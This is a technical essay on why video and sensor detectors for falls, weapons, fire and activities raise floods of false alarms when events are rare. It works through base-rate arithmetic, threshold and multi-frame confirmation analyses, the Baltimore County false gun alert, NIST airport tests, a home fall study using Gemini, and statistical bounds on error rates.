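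The synthetic videos allow a limited test of the effect of age. When Schneider and colleagues trained a network only on generated adults under 65, its recall dropped markedly for toddlers, children and older people. But the older people's movements were also generated, and may not match how frail people really fall.

Genuine footage is scarce because falls are rare. *Elderly Fall Detection Systems* describes a project whose visual sensors recorded only nine real falls by older people in several years. With so few falls to test on, even a large difference between two detectors' results could be due to chance, so researchers use internet videos despite their faults.

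An early study avoided the bias towards spectacular falls, though it used wearable motion sensors rather than video. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, tested 13 published algorithms on recordings from sensors that patients wore on their lower backs. The recordings contained 29 usable falls, mostly by people with a rare brain disease that impairs balance. Average recall was 57%, whereas developers had reported recall of 76% to 97% on acted falls for eight of the algorithms.

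## Why rare events turn small error rates into floods of false alarms

Even a detector that works as well on real footage as it did in testing may produce reports that are almost all wrong. Test sets usually contain many events, but in most real footage nothing happens for hours. The detector can raise a false alarm at any moment without an event, so even a small error rate produces many of them.

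### Precision from recall, specificity and the base rate

Suppose someone cuts footage into N windows of equal length. Let p be the base rate, R the detector's recall and S its specificity. Then pN windows contain an event, and the detector flags RpN of them. The other (1 − p)N windows contain no event, and the detector wrongly flags (1 − S)(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels out N and gives

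Precision = Rp ÷ (Rp + (1 − S)(1 − p)).

The table shows results for a detector with 90% recall and 99% specificity. It compares a test set in which half the examples contain the event with one day of footage, cut into one-second windows, in which the event happens once.

| | Half-and-half test set | One day of footage |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 1,000 | 86,400 |
| Windows with an event | 500 | 1 |
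| Correct detections (average) | 450 | 0.9 |
| False alarms (average) | 5 | 864 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.1% |

The detector is the same in both columns, and only the footage differs. Its reports on the day's footage still carry some information, which is easier to see if the formula uses odds:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (R ÷ (1 − S)).

The last factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, so a report from this detector multiplies the odds of an event by 90 wherever the detector runs. That raises the odds from 1:1 to 90:1 on the test set, but only from 1:86,399 to about 1:960 on the day's footage.

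When events are this rare, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.10% to 0.12%. For half of its reports to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one window in 96,000, a specificity of 99.999%.

The 864 flagged seconds may not all be separate incidents. If each mistake lasted ten seconds, a program that merged neighbouring windows would report about 86 false alarms. But the calculation also assumes that specificity stays the same outside the test, and it often doesn't. The share of clips that the CMDFall model wrongly flagged was 19 times as large in the accident videos as in its own collection. An increase of that size would reduce precision from 0.1% to below 0.01%.

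### A weapon test with few harmless images

The test set for a weapon detector published in July 2026 is even less like ordinary footage than the half-and-half set. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) trained a version of YOLO to find guns, knives and blunt weapons under the single label "weapon". They tested it on 2,191 images, of which only 444 had no weapon, and measured 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall.

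These scores are calculated per box, and the paper does not give the number of weapons in the test images. If weapons were as common there as in the whole collection, there were about 1,900, and the detector found about 1,740 and made about 105 false detections. Some of the 105 may be duplicate or badly placed boxes on real weapons, which would not cause a false alarm. With a precision of 94.3%, the detector's specificity per image could therefore be as high as 100%, if none of the false detections were on the 444 harmless images, or as low as 76%, if each was on a different harmless image.

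Even a perfect result on 444 images would leave a lot of uncertainty about the false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless image in 150 would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 444. If it checked one image a second, it would raise about 580 false alarms a day from a single camera.

The harmless images include people holding phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, which Dumitru and Spînu also used as counterexamples in training. These images are a harder test than empty corridors, though four kinds of object are a small sample of what people carry.

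Dumitru and Spînu say that the detector's similar mean average precision on validation images (94.7%) and test images (94.3%) confirms good generalisation. But the training, validation and test images all come from the same two public collections, which were already split that way. At best, the similar scores show that the network did not simply memorise its training images. They are not evidence about how it performs with other cameras, in other buildings, or on footage in which almost nobody has a weapon.

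The same paper includes a better test of generalisation for a different detector, which recognises fights and vandalism. That detector was 94.3% accurate on validation clips and 86.7% on surveillance clips from a collection not used in its training.

### Choosing a threshold

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real events. When events are rare, precision depends almost entirely on R ÷ (1 − S), the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, so a higher threshold improves precision only if it cuts false alarms by a larger factor than it cuts recall.

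Dumitru and Spînu made their fire and smoke detector stricter by adding filters for confidence, size and colour, and compared the results on 4,306 still images. The share of harmless images flagged fell from 19.4% to 8.9%, but recall also fell, from 89.7% to 53.6%, so the ratio of recall to false alarm rate rose only from 4.6 to 6.0. Operators would receive fewer than half as many false alarms, but a given report would be only slightly more likely to be real.

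The best threshold also depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let q be the probability that a candidate is real, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Reporting the candidate costs (1 − q)F on average, and ignoring it costs qM. Reporting is therefore cheaper whenever

q > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should report anything with at least a 0.1% chance of being real, so it can be worth having even if nearly all of its alarms are false.

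However, q is the true probability, and a network's score may be very different. Suppose half of a network's training examples showed guns, and among the examples that scored 0.9, 90% showed guns, so the odds were 9 to 1. If only one candidate in 10,000 is a gun where the detector is running, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.09%. The chance falls this far even if guns and harmless objects each look exactly the same there as they did in training.

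### Confirmation over several frames

Most alarm systems act only after a detection has lasted for several frames, which removes brief errors but may also miss brief events.

The benefit would be very large if errors in different frames were independent. With a 1% chance of a false detection in each frame, the chance of five in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. But at 25 frames a second, consecutive frames show the same object at nearly the same angle and in the same light, so the network will probably give them similar scores. The table also shows what happens if a false detection has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame and a correct one has a 98% chance.

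| Rule | Chance of a false detection | Chance of detecting a real event |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 1% | 90% |
| Five frames, independent errors | 0.00000001% | 59% |
| Five frames, correlated errors | 0.41% | 83% |

With these correlations, confirmation removes a little over half of the false detections instead of nearly all. It also discards fewer real events, because correct detections persist too.

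In *MULTICAST*, Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2021) found that some of a handgun detector's false detections flickered on and off with varying confidence, while others stayed on one object, such as a drinking glass or a mobile phone. Waiting longer would not have removed the persistent ones.

Olmos and colleagues therefore add a second network to check the detector's results. The detector searches the whole frame with a threshold of only 0.1, so that it misses few guns. The second network then examines a cropped picture of each candidate, and the system raises an alarm if this network confirms a gun in five consecutive frames. A third network then predicts the gun's next position from its last five, so that the system can look there if the detector loses it. The second network can remove an error that lasts across frames only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the detector. Both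 were trained on the same gun images, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

They tested the system on ten short clips from home security cameras. Dumitru and Spînu later made a similar comparison for fire and smoke.

| System | Alarms in clips with the event | Alarms in clips without it |
|---|---|---|
| Handgun detector, any frame | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Handguns, with confirmation | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
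| Fire and smoke detector, any frame | 24 of 24 | 13 of 25 |
| Fire and smoke, with filters and confirmation | 23 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Olmos and colleagues describe their result as an 80% reduction in false alarms, which is the difference between alarms in four of the five gun-free clips and alarms in none. Five clips are far too few for a precise figure, because a system that raised a false alarm in 45% of such clips would have a 5% chance of raising none in five.

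The results on individual frames were more modest. Across five YouTube videos, false detections fell by about 30%, from 648 to 457, while the share of visible guns found rose from 75% to 83%. In one of the videos, however, false detections rose from 77 to 124. These counts include candidates that the second network had confirmed in only one frame, so they mostly measure the effect of adding that network rather than of waiting for confirmation in more frames.

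The fire result is based on more clips, but it doesn't separate the benefit of waiting from the benefit of the colour, size and confidence filters. Its rate of one false alarm in 25 clips would still produce about 58 false alarms a day if the clips lasted a minute each. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector also waits for several frames, and it took 3.2 seconds to report a weapon in a demonstration clip. They did not measure its false alarms on video.

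In *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video*, Qi, Tan and colleagues (2021) name false alarms as a major problem in their gun-detection system. Their camera searches for guns only after it detects movement, which prevents repeated false alarms in a static scene. It then tracks each possible gun and sends a picture to a server only after a small classifier has labelled the object a gun more than three times. A larger classifier on the server rechecks the picture.

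On 998 images of guns and 980 of other things, the larger classifier had a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 96.0%. It misclassified about 40 of the other images, or 4%, as guns. If one in 1,000 of the images reaching the server showed a gun, the classifier's precision would fall to about 2%. The real figure depends on how many harmless objects the camera lets through, and those are likely to be the ones that look most like guns.

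### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

A person can also confirm a detection, but the reviewer's errors may be correlated with the software's too, because both judge the same picture. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025.

The county's schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to search security-camera footage for guns. Omnilert's staff review alerts that reach a set threshold before passing them on (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). School safety staff then either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it.

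Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice and had been eating a bag of Doritos. The software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, and Omnilert's staff approved the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
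- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers with guns drawn ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon.

The state's Inspector General for Education investigated the alert and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the report attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the bag. Allen was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, at a slight angle near the hip or pocket, and a hand in that position would be a proxy cue. Matthews adds that the report also mentioned that the object was reflective.

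Omnilert's explanation focuses more on the image. A spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun, and CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes the company as saying the image closely resembled one. Allen disagreed when police showed him the picture. The two explanations are compatible, because a shiny object may look more like a gun when someone holds it in a certain way. The resemblance would also explain why Omnilert's reviewers approved the alert, although school officials cancelled it within about two minutes.

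The inspector general found no racial bias in the software because, according to The Baltimore Banner, it focuses on moving objects without regard to race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. Software can make more errors for one group even when race is not an input. Checking for this would require comparing false-alert rates between groups, and the Banner does not report such a comparison.

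The larger failure came after the cancellation. Fifteen people in the school system and the police had received the alert, and the principal told investigators that the cancellation notice went unseen until after police had cleared the school grounds. According to the report, someone enlarging the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The report recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, that the schools review how many people receive alerts, and that school executives and police train on the procedure twice a year.

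On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and school and police staff. Their claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. They want damages and a court order to stop the schools using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. A lawyer for the students told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that the case was about people letting AI replace their own judgement. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

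The complaint also says the alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. If that was the network's raw score, it was a poor guide to the chance that the object was a gun. Very few objects in students' hands are guns, so that chance may have been far below 1%.

### How many of the alerts were false?

According to Matthews, the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required staff to notify the police. Several accounts of the case instead give a false-positive rate of 99%, a figure that The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* attributes to the inspector general.

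The two differ because some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Even if all of those alerts had been mistakes, 99% would be the share of alerts that were wrong (1 minus precision), not the share of gun-free footage that the software flagged (1 minus specificity).

Omnilert's monitoring had removed most of the software's errors by then. The inspector general found that it filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 initial flags led to a police notification.

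Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that there are 12 false positives a day in Baltimore County. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so each camera averages one false positive roughly every two years. Engel's figure probably refers to alerts that reached the schools, since 12 a day for two years would be about 8,800, and The Baltimore Banner reports thousands of alerts. If so, and if Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, the software flagged about 300 a day, or about one per camera each month.

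If the cameras run around the clock, they record about 821 million seconds of footage a day, and Omnilert's software would raise one flag for every 2.7 million seconds. The detector with 99% specificity would raise 8.2 million false alarms a day on the same cameras. Omnilert's software may therefore be extremely specific by ordinary standards, but most of its alerts would still be false because guns are so rare in schools.

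Omnilert defended sending doubtful images to reviewers by telling WMAR-2 News that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". Weighing the harm of a missed gun against the harm of a false alarm supports this policy when a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Twelve alerts a day across the district's 165 schools is about one per school every two weeks. But a false alarm that ends with police pointing guns at teenagers does far more harm, and a threshold that makes sense for review could be much too low for an armed response. Omnilert's statement also says that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled, which the procedures at Kenwood did not ensure.

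A low threshold also doesn't help when the camera can't see the gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student while Omnilert's system was active. The company told Undark that the gun was not in view of any camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*). A student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert in May 2026, arguing that it had not adequately disclosed such limits.

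It is harder to establish how often the software misses a gun in view. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that these algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

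## Tests on long recordings of ordinary life

Testing how a detector performs in ordinary use requires hours or days of continuous footage in which events are as rare as they will be in practice. The testers label every event, run the detector on the whole recording, and report the share of events missed and the number of false alarms per hour. The living-room gesture study did this on a small scale.

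### Ten events at Gatwick Airport

*The TRECVid 2008 Event Detection Evaluation*, by Rose, Fiscus and colleagues, describes an early test of this kind, which NIST ran on 100 hours of video from Gatwick Airport. Britain's Home Office had recorded the video with five cameras, for about two hours a day on ten days. Developers could use half of it to build their systems, and NIST scored the systems on the other half. Earlier tests had used about a hundredth as much footage and, according to Rose and colleagues, had significantly overstated how well such systems worked.

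NIST chose ten types of unstaged event, such as travellers running, embracing or raising a phone to the ear. Annotators marked an event whenever a reasonable viewer would conclude that it had happened, even if something partly hid it. Events could start at any moment and last any length, so NIST did not cut the video into clips. NIST matched detections to events one to one, so ten detections of the same embrace counted as one correct detection and nine false alarms.

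The cost score was the one described earlier, which adds the share of events missed to the hourly number of false alarms divided by 200. The 200 comes from two assumptions: a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and each event happens 20 times an hour. A system that outputs nothing would then miss 20 events an hour, which costs as much as 200 false alarms, and dividing by 200 makes its score 1. By these costs, a system that scores above 1 is worse than having no system. (Over, Awad and colleagues (2012), in *TRECVID 2011*, print the weight as 0.05, but the constants beside it give 0.005, or 1 ÷ 200.)

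This standard is not hard to meet. A system that finds a share x of the events lowers its score by x, so it can raise up to 200x false alarms an hour before it scores worse than a system that reports nothing. If the event happens r times an hour, the system makes rx correct detections an hour, and its break-even precision is r ÷ (r + 200). Fiscus and Michel give a rate of 12.7 an hour for phones raised to the ear, so 6% precision would be enough for that event.

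Sixteen teams took part in 2008. The scores below use the best threshold for each system, chosen after the test, so they slightly overstate the systems' performance.

| Event | Best score | Average score | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at a lift but not getting in | 0.0003 | 0.719 | 12 |
| Going the wrong way through a controlled door | 0.354 | 0.790 | 15 |
| Running | 0.851 | 1.000 | 14 |
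| Taking a picture | 0.852 | 0.955 | 6 |
| Leaving a group | 0.973 | 0.994 | 5 |
| Embracing | 0.990 | 1.013 | 5 |
| Raising a phone to the ear | 0.997 | 1.018 | 4 |
| Meeting | 0.998 | 1.003 | 8 |
| Putting down an object | 0.999 | 1.133 | 5 |
| Pointing | 1.000 | 1.061 | 4 |

The best score for the lift event is equivalent to no misses and about three false alarms in 50 hours. Rose and colleagues note that this event and the wrong-way door event could each happen in only one part of the picture, where people were up to half the height of the frame. The other events could happen anywhere in the picture, and most involved arms or objects.

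No entry scored better than 0.997 for phones, so any system that found half of them must have raised at least 99 false alarms an hour (0.5 + 99.4 ÷ 200 = 0.997). At the rate Fiscus and Michel give, it would have made about six correct detections in the same hour.

Progress was slow over the next few years, though a modern network would presumably do much better. Over and colleagues explain that NIST used the same test footage three years in a row because error rates stayed high. This made results comparable across years but gave developers a chance to tune their systems to the test. In 2011, phone use and putting down an object still had the worst scores. In 2012, NIST also let a person spend 25 minutes discarding a system's false detections of an event. Eight teams entered systems both with and without this help, and it improved the average score for five of them, by between 1% and 29%.

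### The successor test

ActEV, which NIST (2019) describes as an extension of the airport test, also requires systems to track the objects involved in each activity. *TRECVID 2024* (Awad, Fiscus and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 round used 16 hours of video and 20 activities. These include texting on a phone and picking up an object. The footage comes from the training site with more than 100 actors, so the script partly determines how often each activity occurs.

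The main score no longer depends on an assumption about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* defines it as the share of activities missed when the threshold allows 0.1 false alarms a minute. That is 6 an hour, or 144 a day from a camera running continuously. Someone searching old recordings might accept this rate, but a household with a fall alarm would not. Developers can still tune their systems to the test, because the test footage has stayed the same since 2022 and each team could submit up to 50 sets of results in 2024.

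### Eight days in an occupied room

The founders of Senecta, a home monitoring company, ran a much smaller test for *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*. They recorded a bedroom with a thermal camera and a microphone for eight days in September 2026, and the camera worked for 98 hours of that time. People lived in the room as usual, and team members also staged falls there.

A simple program saved a short clip whenever movement, or movement together with a sudden sound, passed a threshold. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, then classified each clip as showing a fall or not. The test measured recall on the staged falls and false alarms on 76 hours of ordinary living, which produced 395 clips. This is a reasonable compromise because waiting for genuine falls could take years, and neither recall nor the false-alarm rate depends directly on how often people fall.

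Only nine of the 26 staged falls were visible, all on the one day when the camera had a good view of the floor. The camera then stood lower, behind the bed, and the other 17 falls ended out of view. The program saved a clip for 15 of those 17.

The researchers ran the same clips through two simpler detectors, both built using a public collection of falls staged in a laboratory. One reports a fall when the top of a warm shape drops quickly and stays down. The other applies decision trees to 23 measurements of the shape. The laboratory figures below are for people whose recordings were not used to build the detectors.

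| Detector | Laboratory falls found | Laboratory non-falls flagged | Visible falls at home | Hidden falls at home | False alarms at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 0% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 0 in 395 clips |
| Gemini, one instruction removed | 83% | 0% | 9 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 0 in 73 clips |
| Drop rule | 94% | 1.1% | 7 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 76 in 395 clips |
| Decision trees | 100% | 1.1% | 6 of 9 | 8 of 15 | 45 in 395 clips |

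The decision trees did best in the laboratory, where they found every fall and flagged only 2 of 182 non-falls. In the bedroom they raised 14.2 false alarms a day, and the drop rule raised 23.9. Some of the increase occurred because the program had already selected the clips for movement and noise.

Gemini raised no false alarms but missed five of the nine visible falls. Four of the missed falls ended at the edge of the frame, and its instructions included a rule that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Without that rule, it found all nine falls but also reported a fall both times someone deliberately lay down on the floor. The researchers checked this version on only 73 of the ordinary clips, representing about 14 hours, so the evidence that it rarely raises false alarms is much weaker.

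The count of zero false alarms also depends on a decision the researchers made after seeing the results. One afternoon, Gemini reported a fall when someone dropped behind the bed and came back on all fours. The researchers excluded that afternoon's four hours because they remembered testing the system then, but they had no record of the test and looked into it only because of Gemini's report. If the afternoon counts as ordinary living, the result is one false alarm in 80 hours. The founders also have a commercial interest in a low false-alarm count.

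### The same arithmetic with sound

Detectors that use sound can also do well on short clips but raise many false alarms on long recordings. *EgoTrigger* (Paruchuri, Hersek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for smart glasses that turns on the camera when a microphone picks up the sound of someone handling an object, such as a drawer opening. The system wrongly responded to 7.1% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds and 2.3% in a selected set that included speech. On five full-length videos averaging 12 minutes, it produced 2.4 false triggers a minute.

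These results agree more closely than they seem to. The system checks a new four-second window every two seconds, or 30 times a minute, so 2.4 false triggers a minute is an error rate of 8% per check if each came from a single window. That is about the same as the rate on the environmental sounds. The long recordings produced so many false triggers mainly because the system makes 1,800 checks an hour.

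### Which non-events and which hours count

A detector's false-positive rate depends heavily on what the testers count as a non-event. EgoTrigger responded to 35% of the 251 clips in its main test set that had no sound of anyone handling an object, compared with 7.1% and 2.3% of the non-events in the other two sets.

Broadley, Klenk and colleagues found the same problem in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (2018), a review of 22 studies that tested fall detectors on genuine falls. The studies used worn sensors, cameras and radar. In one of them, Bourke and colleagues measured a specificity of at least 98% on a broad set of movements, but only 83% to 91% on a narrower set of movements more like falls. Rounding makes even the broad figure imprecise, since a reported specificity of 0.99 on 3,466 movements could mean anything from 18 to 51 false alarms. Bloch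 and colleagues assumed that each day contained 30 fall-like movements.

Broadley and colleagues therefore advise against using specificity as a main measure and recommend recall, precision and the F1 score instead. They also reject accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, because non-falls dominate it. One algorithm that Bagalà and colleagues tested was 96% accurate but found only 14% of falls.

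They prefer precision to false alarms per hour because an hourly rate depends on how much of the time the detector had someone to monitor. If someone wears a sensor for half the day, correct detections and false alarms should both fall by about half, leaving precision unchanged. None of the studies of cameras and other fixed sensors reported how long people were in range. In the bedroom recordings, a warm body was in view in only 10% of frames. If that share was the same during ordinary living, a person was in view for only about eight of the 76 hours.

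Precision has a different weakness because it depends on the base rate, which researchers choose when they stage the falls. Gemini correctly reported four visible falls and raised no false alarms, which gives a precision of 100%, but that figure is a poor guide to its precision in a home where someone falls once every three years. If the drop rule continued to raise 23.9 false alarms a day in such a home, it would raise about 26,000 for every fall. It is safer to publish the counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms, along with the total hours and the hours with someone in view, so that readers can estimate precision for a different base rate.

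Testing on only selected hours of a recording can also distort a false-alarm rate. Broadley and colleagues list a study in which Debard and colleagues recorded more than 21,000 hours of video of older people but used only the 24 hours before each of 29 falls, a total of at most 696 hours. An earlier study by Debard and colleagues used 20 minutes of video for each of 25 falls, about 8 hours out of 14,000. The unused hours might contain visitors, cleaning or other activities that cause false alarms.

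### How long a recording has to be

A detector that raises no false alarms in T hours may still raise some later. Suppose false alarms happen independently at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then

P(0) = e^(−λT).

This chance is 5% when λ = ln 20 ÷ T, or about 3 ÷ T. At any higher rate, a recording with no false alarms would be even less likely, so 3 ÷ T is a 95% upper bound on the hourly rate.

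For the 76 hours in the bedroom, the bound is 0.039 an hour, or 0.95 a day. The paper's figure is 1.2 a day because it uses a two-sided interval. If a test produces false alarms, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one false alarm, 6.3 for two and 10.5 for five. Counting the excluded afternoon would raise the bound to 4.7 ÷ 80 an hour, or 1.4 a day.

To show that a detector raises false alarms rarely enough, a recording without any must last three times the shortest acceptable interval between them. Three days are enough to rule out more than one false alarm a day, and three weeks to rule out more than one a week. Falls at home are so rare that they require much longer recordings. If someone falls once every three years, even a detector that finds every fall must raise no more than one false alarm in that time for at least half of its alarms to be real. Confirming this would take nine years of recording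 without a false alarm. By the same calculation, the result from the bedroom is compatible with about 1,000 false alarms for each fall.

Having few events similarly limits how precisely a test can estimate recall. If a detector finds all n events in a test, the 95% lower bound on its recall is 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 72% for 9 events, 90% for 29 and 95% for 59. Gemini's original result of 4 out of 9 is compatible with a recall between 14% and 79%.

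Rose and colleagues cite the Rule of 30 for estimating an error rate rather than just bounding it. The rule requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. A count of 30 has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5, which is 18% of the count. A 90% interval extends about 1.64 standard deviations on each side, or about 30% of the count. A detector that misses one event in ten would need a test with 300 events to reach 30 errors. At Gatwick, people took pictures and went the wrong way through the door too rarely for a 50-hour test to satisfy the rule.

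These calculations all assume that errors are independent, but one television or one badly placed armchair might cause dozens of false alarms. Nine years of recording could come from one home or from a month in each of 108 homes. The formula gives the same bound for both, but the second would be much better evidence of how a detector would perform in a new home.

### Missing labels

People who label long recordings also miss events. When NIST had several annotators check about 35 minutes of airport video for five kinds of event at once, each missed half of the events on average. In a small follow-up, annotators looked for only three kinds at a time and found 5.4 times as many instances of someone putting down an object and 2.6 times as many of someone pointing.

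If a detector finds an event that the annotators missed, the test counts a false alarm. If the labels covered half of the events, a perfect detector would have a measured precision of 50%. At Gatwick, NIST reviewed the unmatched detections most likely to be real and added 185 events to the labels, an increase of 2.5%. One score for taking a picture, a rare event, changed by 0.14 after NIST added four missing events, but most scores hardly changed. Rose and colleagues think this was because the systems made so many other errors. Incomplete labels would lower the scores of better detectors more.

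Real falls are even easier to miss, because researchers often rely on reports from staff or from the person who fell. Ten of the 18 studies in the review that analysed recordings afterwards did not explain how they had identified falls. If nobody reports a fall, a correct alarm is counted as false, and a missed fall is not counted at all. Experts can check reported falls against the sensor signal, but they may reject unusual ones, which would make the test easier.

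Something similar nearly happened in the bedroom study. The researchers had no record of the session with the nine visible falls and discovered it only because Gemini reported four of them. If Gemini had reported none, all nine might have remained among the clips of ordinary living.

### Cost and privacy

Bagalà and colleagues estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring, if each person falls once every three years. This probably helps explain why the 22 studies in the review had a median of only nine participants and 17.5 falls. Recruiting frequent fallers shortens a study, but they may move differently from other users.

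Sharing recordings would spread the cost, but privacy makes this difficult. None of the 22 studies published its recordings of falls, although researchers can request some sensor data from FARSEEING, a European project that has collected more than 300 falls. The Senecta researchers kept their recordings private because the bedroom camera's microphone recorded private conversations, even though its resolution was too low to show faces. Other researchers cannot relabel those clips or run another detector on them, whereas anyone can download the ActEV footage, in which the people are actors.

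## Tests that need no labels and tests that isolate a cause

A tester who can't label weeks of video can still count detections, or film a few short clips to distinguish one possible cause of failure from another. Both tests take little work, but they support narrower conclusions than a labelled recording would.

### A ceiling on precision

Suppose that at most E events per frame can be real, and that a detector makes D detections per frame. With one-to-one matching, each event can make only one detection correct, so

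Precision ≤ E ÷ D.

On the public videos, Rashidi's detectors produced a median of 57 points per frame, compared with an assumed 0.2 taps per frame. If each point counts as a report of a tap, precision cannot exceed 0.2 ÷ 57, or about 0.35%.

However, E has to come from outside knowledge. At the average typing speed that Palin and colleagues measured, E would be about 0.1 and the ceiling would be 0.18%.

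The ceiling also depends on what counts as correct. If a finger stays on the glass for three frames, with five points on the fingertip in each, and all 15 points count as correct, the ceiling rises to 5.3%. It also matters whether precision is measured on raw points or on reported keypresses. In the staged clip, four keypresses and about 1,640 raw points give a ceiling of 0.24%. The full system reported about 32 keypresses, for which the ceiling is 4 ÷ 32, or 12.5%, and the measured precision was 9.4%. The 0.35% therefore limits the precision of the raw points on the public videos, and the finished system might do better.

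A low number of detections doesn't show that a detector is accurate. A program that marked a random spot every fifth frame would have a ceiling of 100% and be wrong nearly every time. The fall model trained on CMDFall reported about the right number of falls in the accident videos but missed nearly half of the real ones.

Counting detections can reveal missed events only if the tester knows a minimum number of real events. Recall then cannot exceed the number of detections divided by that minimum. The UP-Fall model flagged falls in about 1.5% of the accident clips when about 12% contained one, so its recall could be at most 12.5%, and the actual figure was 9.5%.

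### Many frames from a few clips

Rashidi's narrow 95% intervals describe only the clips they came from, and such intervals can be very misleading as a guide to other clips. In an extreme example, one clip has 100 frames with 10 points each, and another has 100 frames with 90 points each. The average is 50. Treating the 200 frames as independent gives a standard error of 40 ÷ √200, or 2.8, and a 95% interval of about 44 to 56. But the frames after the first in each clip add no new information.

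*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, gives a correction. It adds this term to the squared standard error:

(1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of frames, sᵢ and sⱼ are the counts in two different frames of the same clip, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum covers every such pair, in both orders. The example has 19,800 pairs, each contributing 40 × 40, so the added term is 792. This raises the squared standard error from 8 to 800 and the standard error from 2.8 to 28, the same as for two independent observations.

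Real frames are less alike than this, but they are still correlated. Suppose the correlation between frames in the 120-frame staged clip is 0.9 for neighbours, 0.81 for frames two apart, and so on. The clip then has about as much information as seven independent frames. Its interval would be roughly 11.2 to 16.2 points per frame instead of 13.1 to 14.3, and would still apply only to that clip.

Another remedy is to resample whole videos. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict how videos continue, took 27,000 trials from only 704 videos. Trials from the same video shared a scene, lighting and an actor, so the study drew videos at random, with repeats, and kept all the trials from each one. It repeated this resampling 10,000 times and recalculated the scores each time to see how much they varied.

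The same procedure can be worked out exactly for the median of Rashidi's five public clips. A random draw of five clips includes the dialer clip at least three times in 5.8% of cases, and the median is then 2.3 points per frame. The blank-screen clip, with 158.7, is equally likely to set the median. Because 5.8% is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, the interval covers the whole range of the data, from 2.3 to 158.7. The corresponding ceilings on precision run from 8.7% down to 0.13%. We can therefore conclude fairly safely that raw points have low precision, but the figure of 57 is a poor guide to other phone videos.

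Resampling videos does not always matter this much. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) reports that it barely changed the intervals in a video question-answering test with an average of only 1.39 questions per video.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

Some researchers try to estimate a detector's accuracy without labels, which always requires an assumption. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists several common ones, such as that the frequency of each class in the new data is known, or that the model's scores are still calibrated there. Neither assumption is safe for a detector in a new building.

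Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, assume instead that a detector's boxes move less when it is working well. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the detector on a set of images and save its boxes.
2. Run it again while setting some of the network's internal values to zero at random.
3. Pair the boxes from the two runs and average their overlap over all the images. This is the stability score.
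4. Calculate the stability score and the true mean average precision for many labelled image sets, and fit a straight line to the results.
5. Calculate the stability score for the new, unlabelled images and read the estimated precision off the line.

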